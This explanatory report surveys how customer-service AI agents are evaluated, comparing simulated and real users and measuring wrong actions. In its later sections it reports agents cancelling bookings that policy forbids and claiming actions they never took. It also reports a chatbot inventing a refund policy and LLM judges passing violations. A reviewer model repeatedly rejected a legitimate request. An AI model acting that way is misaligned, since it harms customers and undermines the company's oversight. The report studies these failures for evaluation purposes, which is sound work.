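Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers used polite expressions about twice as often as people did, in 39% of messages compared with 20%. But their human participants wrote nearly as many words per message as the simulator, so the difference in politeness seems more general than the difference in length.

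### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into the *User-Sim Index*, a score from 0 to 100 that averages six parts. Four of the parts summarise behaviour, using counts like those in the table above. Each count receives a score:

```
score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)
```

*M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the figure for people, so the score is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7, for very short messages and 47.6 for politeness. The fifth part measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated users as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth part compares the simulator's survey answers with people's answers.

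The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, and the scores of groups of people compared with one another.

| Part | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
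| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | | **92.7** | **76.0** |

More capable models were not consistently better at playing users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

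Communication style accounts for about 42% of the index gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and ratings account for 23%. Neither necessarily affects whether the agent changes the right order. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored less than four points below people on outcomes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people despite an index of only 60.3. The outcome score is therefore more useful than the index for predicting how often an agent will succeed.

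The formula can also make a tiny difference look large. On the subset of 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so it scored 0.

### How much easier simulated users are

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. With 495 human conversations, the margin of error is about four points, so chance can't explain the largest gaps. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" in which customers supply the facts early, put up with errors and rarely become frustrated.

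Four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles instead produced success rates below the figure for human users. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated scripts rather than to more realistic behaviour.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four simulators, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

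| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The nine-point difference between the two Claude models is probably not due to chance, although three runs is a small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Either way, a company that changed both its agent and its simulator between two tests could mistake an easier simulated customer for a better agent.

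### Difficult customers or imperfect actors

Some of the difficulty that participants added to the tasks may have come from playing a role. The easy-mode explanation assumes that real customers would make the tasks harder in the same ways.

In one of the shop tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study, a customer has only $1,131 of credit left on her card for an order of more than $1,160. She wants to split the payment between two cards. If she can't, she wants to know which item is the most expensive and whether she can cancel just that one. If not, she wants to switch everything to the cheapest options, and if that fails too, to cancel the order. A real customer would know what she could afford, but a participant has to keep track of four alternatives on an instruction sheet. Skipping one can lead to the wrong final database even if the agent does everything right.

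Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and the 45 simulated ones described earlier to find out who caused the failures. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with simulated users, and blamed the agent alone half as often. They interpret the human errors as the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people naturally bring to a conversation. That is likely true of some errors, but the count doesn't separate them from mistakes that no real customer could make, such as misreading a study's instruction sheet.

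Role-playing could also make people easier to serve. A participant loses no money when the agent refuses a refund, so they have less reason to argue than a real customer.

Zhou and colleagues reduced careless role-playing by having GPT-5 check how well each participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey, then keeping only the conversations that passed. One of the researchers checked 51 of GPT-5's decisions and judged 34 of the 36 accepted conversations to be good, along with 6 of the 15 rejected ones. The filter probably removed some bad acting, but it may also have removed people who behaved like ordinary inattentive customers.

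Faulty tasks also make the results less certain. Both studies used tasks from the original τ-bench, in which Cuadron and colleagues later found wrong solutions and ambiguous scripts. People and simulators faced the same faults, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute scores, but the faults may not affect both equally. When a script leaves a choice open, for example, simulators might choose the option graded as correct more or less often than people do.

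In each study, people also talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulators kept nearly the same order on the index. But no people talked to this second agent, so it's unclear from the test whether a stronger agent would narrow the gap between people and simulators.

### Differences between groups of people

Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences between real ones. Among participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

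The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, though the second figure comes from a group of only 22 people. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

The agent's errors are a partial clue to the cause. In conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with a wrong input, such as the wrong item (39.0%, against 25.2% with speakers of the standard variety). But participants reported their own dialect, and the study didn't measure how much of it appeared in their messages. The study also kept only white speakers of the standard variety and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

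On the same 18 tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated users was 50.0%, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English. The match is partly accidental, because the researchers chose tasks whose simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Even so, a developer who saw only the 50.0% could not tell that the agent served some customers much worse.

### Calibration error and regression to the mean

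Two success rates can have the same average even if they differ on every kind of task. To detect this, both studies sort the tasks by difficulty and calculate a *calibration error*:

```
calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of
    share of conversations × |success with people − success with simulated users|
```

Suppose an agent succeeds on easy tasks with 90% of simulated users and 80% of people, and on hard tasks with 30% of simulated users and 40% of people. If half the conversations concern easy tasks and half concern hard ones, the average success rate is 60% for both groups, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 10 percentage points.

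Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 15.1 points for participants in the United States. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences were largest on tasks that the agent had never completed with simulated users, where it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks that it had completed 60% of the time with simulated users, where it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The researchers conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones look too easy.

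Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. They used the same five runs to calculate the simulated success rates. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it fails all five runs about a third of the time, and the task is then recorded as having a 0% success rate. A fresh set of simulated users would probably have some successes on it, as real people did. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which results chosen because they are extreme tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

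Regression to the mean could therefore explain some of the unexpected successes on the hardest tasks and some of the failures on tasks with a perfect simulated record. It can't explain why the success rate fell to 39% on tasks at the 60% level. The average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so repeating the 60% tasks should have raised their success rate slightly. But this level contains only three tasks, and one that confused people could account for much of the drop.

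The simplest check would be to rerun the 18 tasks with the same simulator and compare the new results with people's. The study's closest equivalent is a second run in which the prompt told the simulated user to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but chance alone could produce a similar number of moves. If the agent has an even chance of completing a task, two sets of five runs give different numbers of successes about 75% of the time.

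Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks by average success across all the simulators, so one model's lucky runs have little effect on where a task is placed. This makes the calibration errors easier to trust. The errors ranged from 8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 8 between different groups of people.

### What people count as success

People often disagreed with the automatic grade. After the conversations with GPT-5.2, they judged 70.6% of the failed episodes successful and 33% of the passed episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore no more likely to say that the agent had done what they wanted when an episode had passed than when it had failed.

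Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A customer whose request breaks the policy may leave without what she wanted even though the agent handled it correctly. The survey had a separate answer for this case, and 81% of the episodes in which people chose it had passed. Customers also can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that reports a change it never made. And if a task's reference solution is wrong, the customer may be right to disagree with the grader.

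Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward misses most of what users care about, because ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whether the agent passed or failed. This is a good reason to survey users as well as check the database, but a weaker reason to replace the database check, because a satisfied customer may still have the wrong booking.

Simulated users are not a good substitute for surveying real people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. Its answers also indicated greater willingness to use the agent again, but it marked the task as successful slightly less often than people did.

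### Whether agents keep their order

A simulator that raised every agent's score by ten points would still identify the best agent. Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users raise all agents' scores equally, because each study tested only one agent with real people. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with 351 real sessions in which people had agents build things such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by the simulated users' reactions, then compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. A language model labelled both sets of reactions.

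Nine agents form 36 pairs, and a random ranking would match real users' order on about 18 of them. The simulator that Dou and colleagues designed for SimulatorArena matched real users on 30 pairs and reversed their order on 6. This gives a Kendall's τ of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the average for a random ranking. A simulator that used Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users on 26 pairs and reversed their order on 10, for a τ of 0.44.

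The Claude simulator behaved most like real users as a group, but realistic behaviour did not guarantee a better ranking. Simulated users can also approve good and bad work alike. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, while another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

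Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing measures of simulator quality could detect deliberate faults. They changed the simulators in ten ways, for instance by telling them to approve broken work or favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not drop reliably for any of the ten. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults. Human reviewers who read a normal replay alongside a faulty one identified the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting each "unsure" as half correct.

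Simulated users seem to match the preferences of groups more reliably than those of individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chat models with 497 participants, reports that the combined preferences of simulated users correlated with those of real people at 0.98 to 0.99. The simulated users were less accurate about what any one person would prefer.

*GAUGE* (2026) covers 25 agents that carry out tasks for users. A language model judged their conversations, and its ranking of the agents correlated with the automatic reward at 0.94 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did. But the judge preferred the lower-reward agent in 31% of pairs with nearly equal rewards, compared with less than 1% of pairs whose rewards were far apart. These results show that the ranking remains similar when the simulator changes, but because the reference was the automatic reward, they don't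 show whether real people would agree with it.

### Prompts and models trained to act as users

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
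|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less forthcoming, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion than before. The index fell by more than six points. The experiment tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work. But it shows that a developer can't assume a more human-sounding instruction makes the test more accurate.

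Adding a nationality also had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, its calibration error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. A Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The researchers sorted the tasks again for each version, so chance may have contributed to both changes.

Another approach is to train a model to play users. Most simulators are assistants that developers have trained to be helpful and explicit, which customers often aren't. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict the human side of millions of conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported what they were thinking. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward realistic behaviour, including 13 habits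 that make users difficult, such as judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned, adding requirements late and only half answering a question.

On a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey ratings, people scored 91.8 and the larger MIMESIS model scored 80.2. Osim-8B, another model trained to simulate people, scored 80.4, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.7. The larger MIMESIS model's calibration error was 6.9 points, far below GPT-5.5's 18.8.

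The calibration result may be misleading. Phan and colleagues report that their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, exactly the rate GPT-5.2 achieved in the earlier study. Their other human figures match that study too. If they reused the earlier data, they compared simulated users facing GPT-5.5 with people who had faced GPT-5.2. The success rates of 82% to 84% that they found with leading general-purpose simulators could then be higher partly because the agent was better, not only because the simulated users were easier to serve. A simulator that brought GPT-5.5's success rate close to 63.6% might be harder to serve than real people.

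The model also did poorly in the test with apps, games and designs, where it ranked last of the six simulators, both overall and for putting the agents in the right order. Training on user behaviour doesn't seem to produce a simulator that works equally well for every kind of task.

Other researchers train simulators for narrower goals. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators that are rewarded when a judge can't tell their messages from a particular person's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) evaluates whether simulators criticise an assistant at the same moments as real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) observes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate a simulator. This makes these goals hard to compare.

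### Combining simulations with human checks

Simulators still have practical advantages despite these problems. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations with people but about 15,000 with simulated users, which let them compare 31 models. Simulated tests are also easy to repeat, which makes them useful for finding an agent's errors and separating strong agents from weak ones.

For claims about real users, the researchers recommend following the simulations with a smaller set of human conversations. These should cover easy and hard tasks in every domain, and the report should state whether the agents rank in the same order as in the simulations.

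The number of conversations with real people determines how large a simulator error a company can detect. If an agent succeeds with about 64% of people, the margin of error is 13 percentage points with 50 conversations and about 7 with 200. With 50 conversations, a company could therefore detect a simulator that inflates the success rate by 20 points but might miss one that inflates it by 10. Ranking two similar agents takes many more conversations. A company would need about 360 with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

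The choice of participants matters as much as their number. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, their human success rate would have been within one percentage point of the simulated rate, and they would have missed the 11-point gap between dialects.

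## Wrong actions in tasks with real consequences

A benchmark gives an agent a score of zero whether it forgets to record a seat request or cancels a flight the customer can't replace. The table sorts such errors by what the agent does and how fully the business can undo the result.

| Error | Example | Can the business undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden write | The agent cancels and refunds a non-refundable ticket | Only partly, once the seat is resold or the customer has spent the money |
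| Missing write | The agent never enters a new delivery address | Easily before the parcel leaves, hardly afterwards |
| Right action on the wrong record | The agent applies a coupon to another customer's account | Usually, but two accounts need correcting |
| Unwanted side effect | The agent runs the same checkout twice | Yes, if someone notices the second payment |
| False report of completion | The agent says it has issued a refund but never calls the tool | The refund can still follow, but the customer may already have relied on it |
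| Needless handover | The agent passes a request it could have completed to a human colleague | Yes, at the cost of staff time and a longer wait |

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, give the examples of the coupon, the double checkout and the false refund.

A second write can often restore a record, but it can't reverse what happened in between. If an agent cancels a flight by mistake and rebooks it the next day, the fare may have gone up, so it matters how soon someone notices. Customers will probably complain if their request is still open, but they have no reason to report a refund that breaks the policy, so the company has to find that error itself. The conversation may not reveal the error, since most failed attempts on Thinkingbox closed normally and left the wrong records.

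*No Action Without a NOD* (2026) uses a language model to classify airline conversations. The model must first check whether the agent carried out an action that broke the policy. The other labels include an unfulfilled valid request and a safe termination, in which the agent stops without doing harm.

### Forbidden writes in polite conversations

In one τ²-bench episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The automatic grader fails the episode because the database has changed, but a language model that reads the conversation passes it.

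Im (2026) uses this as the running example in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini three times each on 50 airline and 40 shop tasks, first without safeguards and then with each of three sets of safeguards, for 2,160 episodes in total. Without safeguards, the agents made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 episodes, or 11.1% (95% interval 6.1% to 16.5%). This happened in 58 of the 300 airline episodes (19.3%) but only 2 of the 240 shop episodes (0.8%). On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini, with rates of 18.0% and 20.7%.

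Im counts a forbidden write only when the task's reference solution contains no write. This leaves out forbidden changes in tasks that also require a permitted one. The rate also depends on how many tasks call for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution contains no write. If the version Im used has the same number, only 144 of the 300 airline episodes could have added to the count, and about 40% of those did.

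The shop's rate is probably low because comparatively few of its tasks require a refusal, as Im notes, and because its tools enforce more of the rules than the airline's do. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy warns the agent twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. A company may gain more safety by having its tools enforce its rules than by changing models.

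### What a language-model judge misses

A live service has no reference solution to compare its records with, so companies often have a language model judge the transcript instead. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy. When run twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the automatic grade on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the automatic grader had marked as failures.

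To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes and settled their disagreements. They rated 55 episodes fully correct and confirmed 11 forbidden writes, all of which the judge passed. The judge had read shortened transcripts in the main experiment, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added two stronger models. The last two rows of the table show methods that don't use a language model.

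| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Comparison of expected and actual writes | 0 | 2 |
| Automatic grade | 0 | 9 |

Giving the judge models the policy didn't help the weaker ones. It made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it marked most of the correct episodes as failures, along with those containing forbidden writes.

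The comparison in the second-to-last row checks only whether the task called for a write and whether one happened. It was bound to catch all 11 episodes, because Im counted an episode among them only if the task expected no write and the agent made one, which is the same mismatch the comparison detects.

A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which the two reviewers judged the agent's decision about writing to be wrong. The comparison caught the 11 forbidden writes and 13 missing ones, 24 in total. It missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time, and 4 in which no write was expected or made. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53, and the automatic grader caught 40. The comparison is an easy way to find forbidden and missing writes, but it can't show whether a coupon went to the right account.

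It is also harder to use in a live service than in a benchmark. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. But an airline can't do that for "cancel my booking", because the answer depends on the fare, the insurance and the time since booking. A person or program first has to apply the policy to the customer's record.

### Checks before a write

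Stopping a forbidden write is better than finding it afterwards. A check can concentrate on writes because they are few and matter most. Cuadron and colleagues found that writes made up only 14–18% of an agent's steps. Depending on the model, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on shop tasks. (The paper's abstract swaps the two businesses.)

The SABER safeguard pauses the agent before each write, describes the planned change in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes old material from the conversation. With SABER, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on shop tasks. Confirmation prevents changes the customer doesn't want, such as a cancellation when they asked for a different flight. It does little to prevent changes that the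 customer wants but the policy forbids, so preventing those depends on the rule reminder.

Im's safeguards relied on a second model that reviewed each planned write. Depending on the setting, the system only recorded a rejection, sent the agent back to revise its plan, or could eventually block the write and end the conversation. None of these settings significantly reduced forbidden writes. In the episodes Im traced, the reviewing model received a shortened conversation that was missing facts it needed, such as the order's status or proof that the customer had identified herself. It then rejected valid requests. In one case it caused a needless handover by rejecting a legitimate order change five times, until the system stopped the conversation.

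The result is therefore better evidence about this reviewer than about checks in general. Im neither reran the test with the fault repaired nor measured how much of the overall result the fault explains.

A program that applies written rules is an alternative to a second model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that such a program is useful where a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden action without an error, and redundant where the tool already refuses. The rules can be quick to write. For *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a language model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules in a single call, which gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The failed test involved a rule against paying for flight changes with a travel certificate. A company would want to find that gap before going live, because the program gives no warning when a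 rule is missing.

### Skipped checks that happen to do no harm

An agent can also break the rules and still reach the right result. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and says she made it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If she told the truth, the final database is correct and the episode passes.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for such cases in the corrected airline tasks. They used a program that turns the policy into code, listed the information that each write required, and checked whether the agent had looked it up beforehand. Six models each attempted the 50 tasks four times. Among the episodes that contained a write, between 8% and 17% ended in the right state although the agent had skipped a required check. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 of 98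 episodes, and Qwen2.5-72B the lowest. (Im cites these figures as shares of state-changing calls, but Rabinovich and colleagues counted episodes.)

The agents most often skipped a check when changing flights, by not verifying that the new flight was available. Whether these omissions matter depends on whether customers tell the truth about their bookings, and the simulated customers in these tasks mostly do. In another example from the paper, a patient making a clinic appointment claims to be a Gold member, and nearly every agent calculates the discounted price without checking, so a patient who lied would also get the discount.

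*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual writes instead of episodes and finds higher rates. In successful runs by an agent without added safeguards, 25.4% of airline writes and 47.6% of shop writes lacked a required check. The shop had the higher rate here, whereas in Im's results forbidden writes were much rarer in the shop than in the airline. Stricter tools in the shop could explain this difference, since skipping a check carries little risk when the tool will reject a bad request. *PolicyGuide*'s method, which guides the agent through the whole procedure, reduced the rates to 15.6% for the airline and 34.7% for the shop.

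### Sixteen systems on 555 business tasks

CRM-Agent-Bench, a test from the software company Salesforce, covers newer models than Im's 2025 agents and more kinds of business, including payments, travel, IT support and field service. Each of its 555 tasks has a list of checks, which can cover the tool calls, their order, the agent's replies, the records that should change and forbidden actions. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check.

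On this measure, the 16 systems scored between 64.32% and 83.60%. The top eight were within 2.88 points of one another, but running the full set of tasks cost between $4.77 and $191.00. The table shows three of the top eight and Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked twelfth.

| System | All tasks | Customer support | IT support | Travel | Passed in all three runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 89.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% | $16.12 |
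| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 86.4% | 78.5% | 73.5% | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 60.0% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 70.6% | $4.77 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 67.9% | – |

Muse Glimmer did best on customer support, while GPT-5.6 Luna led in IT support but trailed Gemini by almost ten points in travel. A company that chose by overall score would miss these differences. They come from a single run with 66 to 125 tasks per area, so a company should confirm them on its own tasks. Gemini led Opus 5 by only five tasks in that run, which could easily be chance, although Gemini also came first in two repeat runs.

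An ordinary question can lead an agent to cause an unwanted side effect. In one failed episode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took a $15.50 payment, sent the receipt, added 155 loyalty points and logged the sale. The simulated customer then pressed it for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said that it had made up the earlier result and ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and left the customer with 310 points. The checks on the calls, their order and the replies all passed, and only the check on the points balance caught the error.

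In 165 tasks, the list of checks includes something the agent must not do. The 16 systems broke at least one such prohibition in 232 of 2,640 attempts (8.8%). In another 644 attempts (24.4%), they respected the prohibitions but failed a different check, so incomplete or incorrect work was almost three times as common as a breach. The 8.8% includes cases where a tool rejected the prohibited action, so the action changed no records.

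A low breach rate does not necessarily show good judgement. Nemotron Super 3 120B respected the prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of attempts, but it ranked fourteenth overall and made the fewest tool calls. It may have avoided breaches partly by doing less, like the agent that passes refusal tasks by doing nothing.

### What deployed chatbots have done

The best-known case from a live service involved a false statement, not a wrong write. A man booked a flight with Air Canada after a death in his family, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against it. According to the company blog post *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions.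 The tribunal found this argument remarkable and ruled that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

This error is closest to the false report of completion in the table at the start, except that the chatbot misstated the rules rather than its own actions. Most of the benchmarks' graders are poorly suited to detecting it. Comparing databases would not reveal it, because no record changed. A search for required facts would also miss it, because the search checks only for what the agent should have said, not what it added. If the chatbot had been able to issue refunds, the same misunderstanding could have led to a forbidden write, which a database comparison would catch.

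The ruling still matters to companies elsewhere. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discusses its relevance to South African businesses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for them.

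Legal cases show who bears the cost of an error, but not how often errors happen, and they overrepresent some kinds of error. A customer who relied on a false promise has a reason to sue and a message to show as evidence. When a customer instead receives a refund against the policy, they have neither, and the company may correct its books without telling anyone.

### Wrong actions per 10,000 requests

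Without published error rates from live services, a company can make a rough estimate from benchmark results:

```
expected forbidden writes = requests × share at risk × error rate
```

The *share at risk* is the share of requests in which the policy rules out something the agent could do. The *error rate* is how often the agent does it anyway. The table applies two error rates to 10,000 requests. The first is the estimated 40% for the GPT-4.1 models on airline tasks that call for a refusal, and the second is the 8.8% from CRM-Agent-Bench. Both columns assume that a live agent errs as often as in the benchmark and that nobody intervenes.

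| Share of requests at risk | At a 40% error rate | At an 8.8% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 9 |
| 5% | 200 | 44 |
| 20% | 800 | 176 |

The share of requests at risk of a wrong action matters as much as the choice of agent, but it can't be taken from a benchmark. Nearly half of Im's airline tasks are at risk because they were designed to test refusals. A real airline receives many routine requests and could measure its share from its own records.

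Finding these errors afterwards would also take work. Out of 200 forbidden writes, a judge that passes 10 out of 11 would miss about 180, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would miss about 110. If it also failed a fifth of the correct conversations, as it did in Im's sample, staff would have to review almost 2,000 conversations that had no errors.

The errors would probably come in clusters. An agent that misreads one fare rule will repeat the mistake with every customer the rule affects, so a company might see none for weeks and then dozens after a policy change. Im's results show this clustering. If the 540 episodes had been independent, the 95% interval for the rate of forbidden writes would have been about 8.5% to 13.8%. Allowing for repeated attempts at the same tasks widened it to between 6.1% and 16.5%.

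The error rate could be lower in live services than in benchmarks. Task writers choose cases in which the agent is more likely to break a rule, and newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1. A company can also build its rules into its tools or require approval for large refunds.

Other differences could make it higher. Real customers sometimes lie, which would turn some of the harmless skipped checks into forbidden writes. Agents also succeed less often with speakers of some dialects. And a company's systems may not show the agent the fact that makes an action forbidden. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this with 60 risky requests that looked acceptable from what the model could see. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. A better model would not solve this problem unless it could look up the missing fact.

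A company could measure its own error rate in a trial where staff check every write, but confirming a low rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that forbidden writes occur in fewer than 0.1% of at-risk requests, it would need about 3,000 at-risk requests with no forbidden writes. If 5% of requests are at risk, staff would have to check the outcomes of about 60,000 requests.
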